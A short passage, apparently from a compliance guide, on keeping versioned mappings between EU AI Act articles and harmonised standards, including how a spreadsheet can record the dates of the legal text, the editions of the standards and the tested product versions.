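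Dhiman publishes the mapping in a machine-readable form with a version history. Paul and Nandy store thresholds as separate, documented settings, which a provider can update when a new standard prescribes a different value. A company that uses a spreadsheet can get most of the same benefit by adding the date of the legal text, the edition of each standard and the tested version of the product to every row. The rows for Articles 9, 10, 12 and 15 will need attention first, because the standards for them are still drafts. When the Commission cites one of these standards, the company should compare its test method with the one in the standard and record any difference, even if its filter has not changed.
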